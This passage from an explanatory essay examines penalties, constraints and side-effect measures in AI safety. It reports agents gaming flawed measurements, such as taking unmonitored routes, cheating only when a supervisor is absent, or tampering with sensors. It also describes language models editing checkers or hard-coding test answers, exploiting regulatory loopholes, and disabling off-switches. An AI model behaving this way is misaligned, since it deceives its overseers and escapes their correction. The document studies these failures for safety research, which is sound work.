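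Adjusting the weight doesn't automatically solve this. With the plain update rule, x oscillates around π/6 or gets stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates by making λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, x settled at the correct value for every limit they tried.

### Choosing at random

In reinforcement learning, the system can usually randomise its choices, so it can meet a limit on average while exceeding it on some runs. In the cosine example, suppose the system chooses 0 half of the time and π/2 the other half. Its average sine is 0.5, exactly at the limit, and its average cosine is also 0.5, which is better than the 0.866 it gets from choosing π/6 every time. But on half of its runs, the harm is double the permitted level. This may not matter for broken parcels, but a designer worried about a rare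 disaster would want a limit on each run, or on the probability of a bad one.

Fixed weights still fail when randomising is allowed, for a different reason. Consider an invented problem with only one state. A fast action earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of harm, a safe action earns 0 and causes 0, and average harm must not exceed 0.3. If the system takes the fast action with probability p, its average reward and average harm are both p, so the best permitted policy takes the fast action 30 percent of the time. With a fixed weight, the score is

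p − λp = (1 − λ)p.

The system should always take the fast action if λ is below 1 and never take it if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every value of p scores zero, so the score can't steer training toward 0.3 rather than 0.9.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a more natural task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

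Suppose each step at the base earns 1 and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base every other step, which is as often as it can, and doesn't have enough time left for both regions. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. Constrained problems often need a policy that randomises, but an ordinary reward always has a best policy that doesn't, so in those problems several policies must tie at the correct weight.

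Adjusting the weight as the system runs avoids the tie by making the system switch between actions. In the one-state problem, the system takes the fast action while λ is below 1, and each fast step raises λ by 0.7η. Once λ is above 1, it takes the safe action, and each safe step lowers λ by 0.3η. Over a long run the rises and falls must balance, so the system takes about three fast steps for every seven safe ones. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, this kind of switching meets the limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward.

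The policy at any one moment is wrong, so if engineers stop training and deploy it, they get a system that either always takes the fast action or never does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train the policy to take the current weights as an input, and they keep updating those weights after deployment as a running record of how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that guarantees about averages can hide repeated violations, which makes such guarantees a poor fit for safety-critical systems. They also warn against fixing λ even at its optimal value, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy". One of their methods adds a small bonus for randomness and a term that steadies λ, so that the problem has a single solution and training settles on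 it. In the one-state problem, with a bonus of 0.1 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), a weight of about 1.085 would give exactly 30 percent. They add that training with a slightly stricter limit can keep the final policy from violating the real limit.

### What a single reward can express

In the one-state problem, no ordinary reward can rank policies the way the constraint does, whether or not the reward has the form R − λP. Under the limit of 0.3, a policy gets better as p rises to 0.3, and worse after that. Any ordinary reward for this problem gives an expected score that is a straight line in p, and a straight line can't rise and then fall.

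Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a result about any objective built from several rewards. A single numerical reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the objective's ranking of all policies only if a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards also does. No such reward can reproduce the ranking given by a constrained objective, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or none can.

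The result depends on what it means to express a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate think this requirement is too weak, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That seems right for safety. A designer cares whether the reward ranks a slow robot that stays within the limit above a fast one that slightly exceeds it, even if neither is the best possible.

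They show that two other kinds of instruction have the same problem. One is caution about risk. People may prefer a guaranteed 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but none of the standard formulas for risk aversion can be turned into an ordinary reward when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. The other is about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for that in one known environment by working out which states allow a return, but no single reward works in every environment. Specialised reinforcement learning algorithms can still handle many of these tasks, so the limitation applies to the single reward and not to reinforcement learning as a whole.

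### Putting safety strictly first

*Lexicographic ordering* is a stricter alternative to a limit. It ranks policies by safety first and uses performance only to break exact ties, so no gain in performance can make up for any increase in harm.

Standard theories of rational choice rule out putting safety strictly first, through an assumption called *continuity*. If someone prefers a delivered parcel to no delivery, and no delivery to an injured worker, then some gamble between the delivery and the injury must be as good to them as no delivery. Someone who puts safety strictly first would refuse every such gamble, however small the chance of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava et al., 2025) identifies when preferences need a lexicographic reward, which has two ranked components, instead of a single number. It finds that the best policies under lexicographic rewards keep many convenient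 properties of the best policies under ordinary rewards, while those under constraints do not. One inconvenience of constraints, which Ding and colleagues mention, is that the best policy often depends on where the agent starts.

Lexicographic ordering puts any reduction in risk ahead of any gain in performance, which is impractical because nearly every useful action carries some risk. If plan A breaks one item in ten shifts and a parked robot breaks nothing, leaving the robot parked ranks higher, even if plan A would deliver a million parcels. A very large λ causes the same over-caution, but designers can reduce it by choosing a smaller λ. Lexicographic ordering has no such number to adjust.

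Exact ties are also rare when harm is estimated from data. Two policies may have estimated breakage rates of 0.1001 and 0.1003, with the difference due entirely to chance. The ordering ranks the first higher even if the second delivers twice as many parcels.

An obvious repair is to treat small differences in harm as ties, but this can make the ranking go in a circle. Suppose differences of up to 0.1 breakages count as ties:

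| Policy | Breakages | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 5 |
| Fast | 0.16 | 10 |

Medium beats slow and fast beats medium, because each pair ties on safety. But slow beats fast, because they differ by 0.16 on safety. The designers can avoid this cycle by treating all policies below a fixed limit on harm, d, as equally safe, which again gives a constraint.

### Limits on a flawed measurement

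The main objection to all of these proposals is that they change how the system uses P but not P itself. If the recorder misses half of the breakages, a limit of one recorded breakage per shift allows two real ones. Designers who know the detection rate can tighten the limit, but they could equally have compensated by raising λ.

A limit of zero does better than a fixed weight when detection is partial. With half of the breakages recorded and λ = 2, the robot picked plan B. A limit of zero rules out plan B because the plan still produces some recorded breakages on average. This would hold even if the recorder caught only one breakage in a hundred, given enough shifts to notice. But if the recorder gives false alarms, and every plan that makes deliveries sets one off occasionally, only a parked robot can meet the limit. Neither a limit nor a penalty accounts for harm that is never recorded.

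Ramirez and colleagues recognise part of this. They say a penalty may suit a problem better than a constraint, for example when a proxy quantity has no clear threshold and a hard limit would be more exact than the problem justifies. They also accept that a system can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though they reply that a penalty is no more likely to carry over. Both points mean that the argument for constraints depends on having a P that designers trust.

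Maximising R under a limit can also favour the plans whose harm the recorder undercounts most. Suppose two fast plans each break two items per shift, and the recorder records every breakage in the first plan but only half of those in the second. A limit of one recorded breakage per shift rules out the first plan and permits the second, although the two are equally harmful.

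## How a system can get round a penalty

The warehouse robot can avoid both a penalty and a limit if one route to the dock has no camera. In the earlier version of plan C, that route added no time. Suppose instead that it is a little longer, so plan C delivers 9 parcels a shift and still breaks three items, none of which the recorder detects.

| Plan | Parcels | Actual breakages | Recorded breakages | Score | True value |
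|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 − 3λ | 4 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Plan C is the worst of the three for the owners, but it outscores plan A at every weight λ because neither plan has any recorded breakages to penalize. It also outscores plan B when λ is above 1/3.

Suppose the owners start with λ = 0.2. Plan B scores 9.4, so the robot picks it and the owners get a true value of 4. They decide that three breakages a shift is too many and raise λ to 2, which matches their true loss from each breakage. Plan B's score falls to 4, the robot switches to plan C, and the true value falls to 3. The robot now delivers one fewer parcel a shift and breaks just as many items. But recorded breakages have fallen from three to zero, so the change looks like a complete success in the owners' records.

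If the unfilmed route had not existed, the same increase would have made the robot switch from plan B to plan A, raising the true value from 4 to 6. So whether a heavier penalty helps depends on what other options the robot has.

A camera on the route could restore the benefit even if it missed some breakages. At λ = 2, it would have to catch more than half of them.

### Four gaps in a penalty

The missing camera is one of several gaps that a system can use, and each calls for a different repair.

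A penalty may define the harm too narrowly. If designers penalise a cleaning robot only for breaking white vases, it can still break blue ones without penalty. They can widen the definition, but a penalty for breaking anything would also discourage the robot from flattening empty boxes.

Another party may do the harm. Suppose the recorder counts only the parcels that the robot itself drops. The robot can then load fragile parcels onto a conveyor belt that runs too fast, and the belt drops them. If the designers charge the robot for everything that happens to a parcel afterwards, it also pays for other people's carelessness. (Side-effect penalties face a similar problem when a system can build the other party itself, as a subagent.)

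The harm may also fall outside the time or place that the designers measure, as it does in plan C. The Absent Supervisor puzzle is a harmless example that depends on time. A supervisor is present on half of the runs, and the agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only on those runs. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an unsupervised shortcut scores 47 but is truly worth 17, while the safe detour scores 41 and is worth 41. Those figures give the following averages:

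| Policy | Visible score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

An agent that always takes the shortcut does worse than an honest one, even on the visible score. An agent gains only if it checks for the supervisor and takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Çağatan and Zhao found that their four untrained language models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The models therefore incurred the penalty, perhaps because their prompts didn't mention it.

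Training may have changed this. The trained 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40 visible points and 25 true points. If the text version keeps the original points, an agent would match those averages by taking the shortcut on every unsupervised run and the detour on about two thirds of the supervised runs. With those points, an agent that always took the shortcut couldn't average more than 32 visible points.

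Finally, the system may change the measurement. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced the tomato-watering puzzle, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a bucket makes every plant look watered. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the best possible true score is about 15 and the best visible score about 55, so a system can get a far higher visible score by using the bucket than by watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5 on both measures, so it apparently didn't use the bucket, though it didn't water many plants either. A warehouse robot could similarly avoid a penalty by turning the breakage camera to face a wall.

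Penalising a model for signs of misconduct in its visible reasoning can also hide the misconduct without ending it, according to research by Baker and others summarised in *Countdown-Code*.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online reference site that covered AI alignment, gives a reason to expect that when designers close one of these gaps, another will take its place. Suppose a system ranks option X highest, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The system may then choose the option most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty, because whatever made X attractive probably makes similar options attractive too.

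The article's example is a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As its programmers make it more capable, it comes up with a plan to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty, and then the same thing happens with another plan.

| The programmers penalise | The system's next plan |
|---|---|
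| Giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the prohibited list | Develop a new drug |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to do it |
| Machines that do it | Pay people to do it |
| Anyone giving such drugs without consent | Advertise heroin so that people choose it |
| AI systems persuading people to use drugs | Go back to taking out the rubbish |

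After the last patch the system seems safe. It then becomes more capable again, until the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists. It also finds a strategy that none of the penalties covers, which is to alter people's brains to make them produce their own opiates.

Good behaviour after a patch therefore doesn't show that the patch is complete, because the system may not have found the next option yet. Similarly, if the warehouse owners tested λ = 2 while the unfilmed route was closed, the robot would pick plan A on every test, but it would switch to plan C when the route opened.

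The argument has three preconditions.

1. Something is searching for options that meet a criterion, so that blocking one option leads the search to a similar one.
2. The domain is too rich for the designers to describe every neighbouring option. Noughts and crosses is simple enough. A designer who penalises the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none does the same job.
3. The designers can't define exactly what they value. Chess programmers don't need an endless series of patches to say which positions count as wins, because the rules of chess define a win exactly.

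The training algorithm can do the search in the first precondition, as it did for the robot whose policy was only three stored numbers. The second precondition is the most likely to fail in practice, since designers can sometimes restrict what a system is able to do. The third holds for nearly any task that involves people. Arbital's example is the word "poisonous", which is a single idea to a person but an extremely complicated set of molecules to a chemist. This is the intuition behind the minimum number of bits that a safe score has to contain.

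The article also points out that people behave this way. When a law bans a profitable practice, a business may adopt a similar one that barely complies. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early computer program, did something similar in a tournament when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules kept some ships back from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers slowed the swap in later tournaments, but by Lenat's account the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

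Arbital recommends giving a system a set of approved options, instead of every conceivable option minus a list of banned ones. If the designers forget to approve an option, the system is only less useful, whereas forgetting to penalize a harm permits it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that he basically agreed with the article but drew a different lesson from it. He thought people were unlikely ever to build a system that maximises X and uses an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". In his view, if designers can't explicitly define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. He read the article as an argument against one kind of design, and expected reasonable people to work on other kinds.

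In reply to Christiano, the other side traced the disagreement to the first precondition. Christiano had in mind "approval agents", which choose actions by whether an overseer would approve of them. The other side bet that such agents would also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options once someone worked out their design in detail. If so, blocking one option would again lead them to choose a similar one.

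Christiano's remark hasn't held up as a forecast about engineering in general. Designers of robots and language models do subtract ad hoc penalties from a score and train on the result. But they mostly do so with systems they can watch and retrain, where they can usually replace a failed penalty easily. His remark may still be right about systems that designers could no longer correct, like the one at the end of the happiness story. It also doesn't address what to do about the flawed scores already in use.

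### Learning from the patches

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that a system should treat patches as examples of a general rule. If the cleaning robot has patches against breaking white, blue and red vases, it should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong noted that even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light. He hoped that enough varied patches would let a system infer restrictions that nobody had written down, even ones about quite different subjects. He also saw a danger that the system would learn to manipulate the person writing the patches.

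The proposal works best when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule listing which colours of vase not to break. But if the owner delivers each penalty by pressing a button, "don't let anyone press the button" is also simple, and it fits every example just as well. Arbital makes a related objection, that examples chosen by people are unlikely to cover every way an option can be bad.

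*Countdown-Code* gives limited support to Armstrong's idea. In its experiments, a model receives an arithmetic puzzle and a program that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the checking program or the puzzle itself. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which showed cheating, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it when the checker accepted its answer. The model cheated on more than 96 percent of its final evaluation. When they added a penalty for cheating during the reinforcement learning, the rate stayed below 20 percent and the model got better at solving the puzzles.

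The model was also tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems where cheating meant writing expected answers into the code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 3 percent cheated before any of this training and 38 percent afterwards. With larger penalties for cheating on the arithmetic puzzles, the figure fell to 15 percent. Those penalties had covered only edited files, yet they also reduced this different form of cheating. The rate was still five times the original, so the penalties mostly limited the increase in cheating that the training caused.

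### Penalties where every exploit is detectable

Larger penalties consistently worked better in *Countdown-Code*, the opposite of what happened with plan C. In this environment, a model can pass the check with a wrong answer only by editing a file, and a simple comparison of the files before and after reveals every edit. In Arbital's terms, the second precondition fails, because the designers can describe every exploit similar to a banned one.

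The penalties worked even though the model could still gain by cheating on puzzles it couldn't solve. A correct solution earned 1 point, a failed one earned nothing, and an exploit earned 1 minus the penalty. The penalties therefore made solving a puzzle worth more than cheating, but even at the largest of the three, 0.75, cheating earned 0.25 points more than failing.

Few real tasks have such a complete detector. *Countdown-Code* covers cheating that a model does openly in a single response, and doesn't claim to represent misconduct spread across a long task or cheating on the open web.

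### Patching simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching where the neighbours are harder to list. They built 72 simulated rule systems. They made 32 by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had later closed loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 were retellings of those in invented worlds.

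The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, then wrote a plan in ordinary language, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model converted the plan into actions, simulated the consequences and scored them. After each round of training, the procedure turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the first model's instructions. A plan that broke a patch received no reward.

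A model trained on the score rediscovered the loopholes behind 61 percent of the removed amendments, compared with 54 percent for the best of three methods that searched without updating the model.

Liu and colleagues then multiplied all the negative points in the historical systems by factors from 0 to 20, leaving the positive points unchanged. In the social media simulation, for example, a plan normally lost 10 points if the platform removed its content and 100 if it suspended the account. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Even at 20 times the normal penalty, it found most of the historical ones.

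This is roughly what we would expect from the plan C example. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues measured whether training ever found a plan that matched a known loophole, not how often the trained model used one, so a penalty that made loopholes rare without eliminating them would hardly change the result. Second, the training rewarded plans mainly for how they ranked against others in the same batch, so multiplying a penalty mattered only where it changed the ranking.

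Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems. By the end, the model had found 219 distinct loopholes and the procedure had written 198 patches. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the model kept the same underlying exploit and adapted its plans to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the patches addressed how an exploit looked but did not address the mechanism that made it work.

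The patches had some effect. Scores peaked early in most of the five systems and then declined, and in four of the five, no plans passed in the final round. A long enough list of prohibitions apparently blocked nearly everything the model tried, possibly including some legitimate plans.

The model had read every earlier patch, the material Armstrong wanted a system to learn from. But training rewarded high-scoring plans that followed the literal wording of those patches, so the model had no incentive to infer their purpose. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative.

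All of this took place in simulations that language models ran and judged. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the judge's decisions on whether a plan matched a known loophole, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with them on 93. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of the economic damage such plans would do.

### Penalties written during training

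The most favourable evidence for repeated patching comes from October 2026. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties to a reward model's score while training is under way. Its reward is

(reward model's score) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the response triggers)

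which is a combined objective with λ = 0.5 and a P that keeps changing.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that training is currently reinforcing and writes at most one new penalty. To reduce flukes, the flaw must appear in responses to at least two different prompts, and a second check rejects any penalty that duplicates an existing one. A smaller model then checks every new response against all the current penalties. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

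Baldo and colleagues trained models on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories, for 200 steps each. They compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone, and measured real quality with outside benchmarks. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100. The late figures are averages over the last 50 steps.

| Training method | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
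|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under Dynalize, "Okay" also spread until a penalty covered it. The final Dynalize models scored lower than the others on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks, so the penalties helped where the main score was wrong.

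The list of penalties still shows signs of the nearest unblocked strategy. In counselling, the method penalised unrequested scientific explanations at step 25. It then added penalties for explaining the clinical reasons for an exercise (step 57), giving short lectures on symptoms (step 102), explaining why a technique works (step 162) and explaining a technique before proposing it (step 177). The model may have been moving from one banned form of lecturing to the next, or the check for duplicates may have missed the overlap. The method was still adding new penalties at step 187, so 200 steps were not enough to resolve the problem.

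Retraining the reward model didn't remove the need for patches. Baldo and colleagues used the penalised behaviours to make about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model on the combined set. The next counselling model hacked the new version too, mostly in different ways.

Dynalize probably worked better than the patches in the simulated regulations for two reasons. The flaws it penalised were all in the text of the response, and a judge read every response, so the model could not misbehave anywhere that went unmeasured. The reward model also contained a lot of information about what people like, so when a penalty ruled out one way of raising the score, some of the remaining ways were real improvements.

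The penalised flaws were problems of style and quality, such as padding and stacked questions, not serious harms. Baldo and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on very similar prompts, and they acknowledge that training on many tasks at once could produce hacks that are harder to detect. In the main results, the same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, though two other judges confirmed the counselling results. The model's abilities also changed little over 200 steps compared with those of the system in the happiness story, which gains new kinds of options after each patch. The method can penalise a flaw only after it has appeared in the model's responses. That delay is tolerable for a story about the galaxy, but not for a harm that is serious even if it happens once.

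## Penalties on side effects

Designers can write specific penalties only for harms they have seen or thought of. A *side-effect penalty*, also called an *impact measure*, is meant to cover the rest in advance. It subtracts points for how much the system changes the world or its own power to affect it. If this worked, the score could discourage harms such as broken vases, shorted sockets and damaged walls without designers having to list them.

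Some large, irreversible changes are the point of the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. It must break eggs, so a strict limit on irreversible change would forbid the job. They prefer a penalty, because a suitable weight lets a large reward for the omelette outweigh the broken eggs, while the small gain from walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the broken vase. At each step the agent receives

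r(s, a) − λ d(s₁; s₁′)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s₁ is the state that results, s₁′ is the *baseline* state with which the designers compare it, and d measures how far apart the two are. Designers can choose the baseline and the measure of deviation separately, and each can go wrong in its own way.

### Two penalties in a world with one vase

Suppose a robot has to get from a shelf to a dock. The short route runs through a vase and breaks it, and the long route goes around it. Each route takes one step in either direction. The owners give the robot a reward of 1 for arriving by the short route and 0.9 for arriving by the long one. This world has four states, because the robot is at the shelf or the dock and the vase is whole or broken.

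*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, asks which states the robot can still get to. Write ρ(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γ^N if the robot needs N steps to get there, and 0 if it never can. With γ = 1, it simply records whether y is reachable. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s₁; s₁′) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max{ρ(s₁′; y) − ρ(s₁; y), 0}

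The baseline here is the robot waiting at the shelf with the vase intact. From there it can reach all four states. After the long route it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. After the short route it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The short route scores 1 − 0.5λ and the long route scores 0.9, so the robot takes the long route if λ is above 0.2.

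*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Its designers were Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. (Turner is the author of the later essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target.) The designers of an AUP agent supply some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could collect by taking action a and then pursuing only that goal. The agent maximises

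R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

The top of the fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with waiting. The bottom puts that change on a common scale.

Suppose the vase world has three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds, with a discount factor of 0.9. A goal that holds from now on has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that the robot can bring about one step later has a value of 9.

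| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot is at the dock | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| The vase is broken | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Total change from waiting | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The waiting column adds up to 28, so the scaled penalty is 1/28 for the long route and 12/28 for the short one. With λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the long route scores about 0.88 and the short route about 0.71.

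Most of that difference comes from the first auxiliary goal. Without it, the robot would break the vase unless λ were above 1.8. Turner and colleagues avoid picking the right goals by generating them at random. In this world, about half of all random reward functions are highest in a state where the vase is whole, and breaking it makes each of those harder to satisfy. They claim more broadly that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

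### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt, which they call *interference*.

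The *inaction baseline* compares the world with what it would have become if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. This baseline creates another bad incentive, *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent may be penalized for it at every step until the end of the run. The agent can collect the reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

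*Stepwise inaction* resets the baseline at every step to the state that would have followed if the agent had waited instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, in the same step that it is rewarded for doing so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices with a simple learning agent. They tried eight penalty weights for each design and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, so a badly chosen weight can't explain the failures. The results below are for discounted relative reachability. In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent's quickest route is to push the box into a corner, where no one can retrieve it.

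| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Mostly good | Good | Bad |
| Starting state | Bad | Good | Good |
| Inaction | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stepwise inaction | Good | Good | Good |

The agent with no penalty almost always left the rescued vase alone. Adding a side-effect penalty with the inaction baseline made it break the vase every time.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, which takes the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, and compares how each would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase falls only in the rollout that follows the action.

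Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The crash would also spill the coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A baseline of "keep following the road" would fix this, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

### Choosing the measure of deviation

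Before relative reachability, researchers often measured side effects only by whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. This *unreachability* measure takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, however small, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. In the box world, moving the box in any direction is irreversible, so the safe path and the harmful one receive the same penalty. The agent took the harmful path under all three baselines.

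Relative reachability does distinguish these cases, though less sharply than one might expect. Suppose a world has many vases that a robot can break separately. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2^(−k). The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the eleventh less than 0.001. A robot that had already broken ten would have almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. That could help, but it would again require finding out what people value.

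Designers must also choose whether to penalise only losses of ability, as relative reachability does, or gains as well, as AUP does. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because the designers must stay able to correct the agent. Suppose that in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, people can switch it off. An agent that disables the switch can then achieve more than it could in the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone does not apply to that gain.

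The same example shows why AUP needs rollouts. If the one auxiliary goal is staying switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996, then disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. If the agent waits one step and can still disable the switch afterwards, the goal is worth 249. The difference is only 1, although the agent would lose the whole 250 if it were shut down. The penalty is larger when the comparison lets the agent keep waiting until people switch it off.

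Penalising gains has a price of its own. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stop an agent from making desirable changes.

### Tests in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared variants of AUP in five gridworlds. In these, a well-behaved agent doesn't push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

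| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

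The full version of AUP used stepwise inaction and counted both gains and losses. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed every test if it had used stepwise inaction and counted gains. The differences in the table therefore seem to come more from the baseline and the treatment of gains than from the choice between states and goals.

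The default was thirty random auxiliary reward functions, but five were enough. This is the paper's best evidence that abilities are correlated, since a designer would have to draw a huge number of unrelated functions before finding one that resembled "avoid side effects".

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared only a single step. The penalty weight λ also had an upper limit. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent couldn't achieve any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. The reward for finishing was also 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

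### SafeLife

These grids have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released with *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Its levels are randomly generated and have billions of possible states. An agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, and the damage can spread.

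In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove certain patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. Random reward functions over such a large world would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with ordinary training and with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

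| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of ordinary training | AUP's reward, compared with ordinary training | Simple change penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Low side effects too, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
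| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

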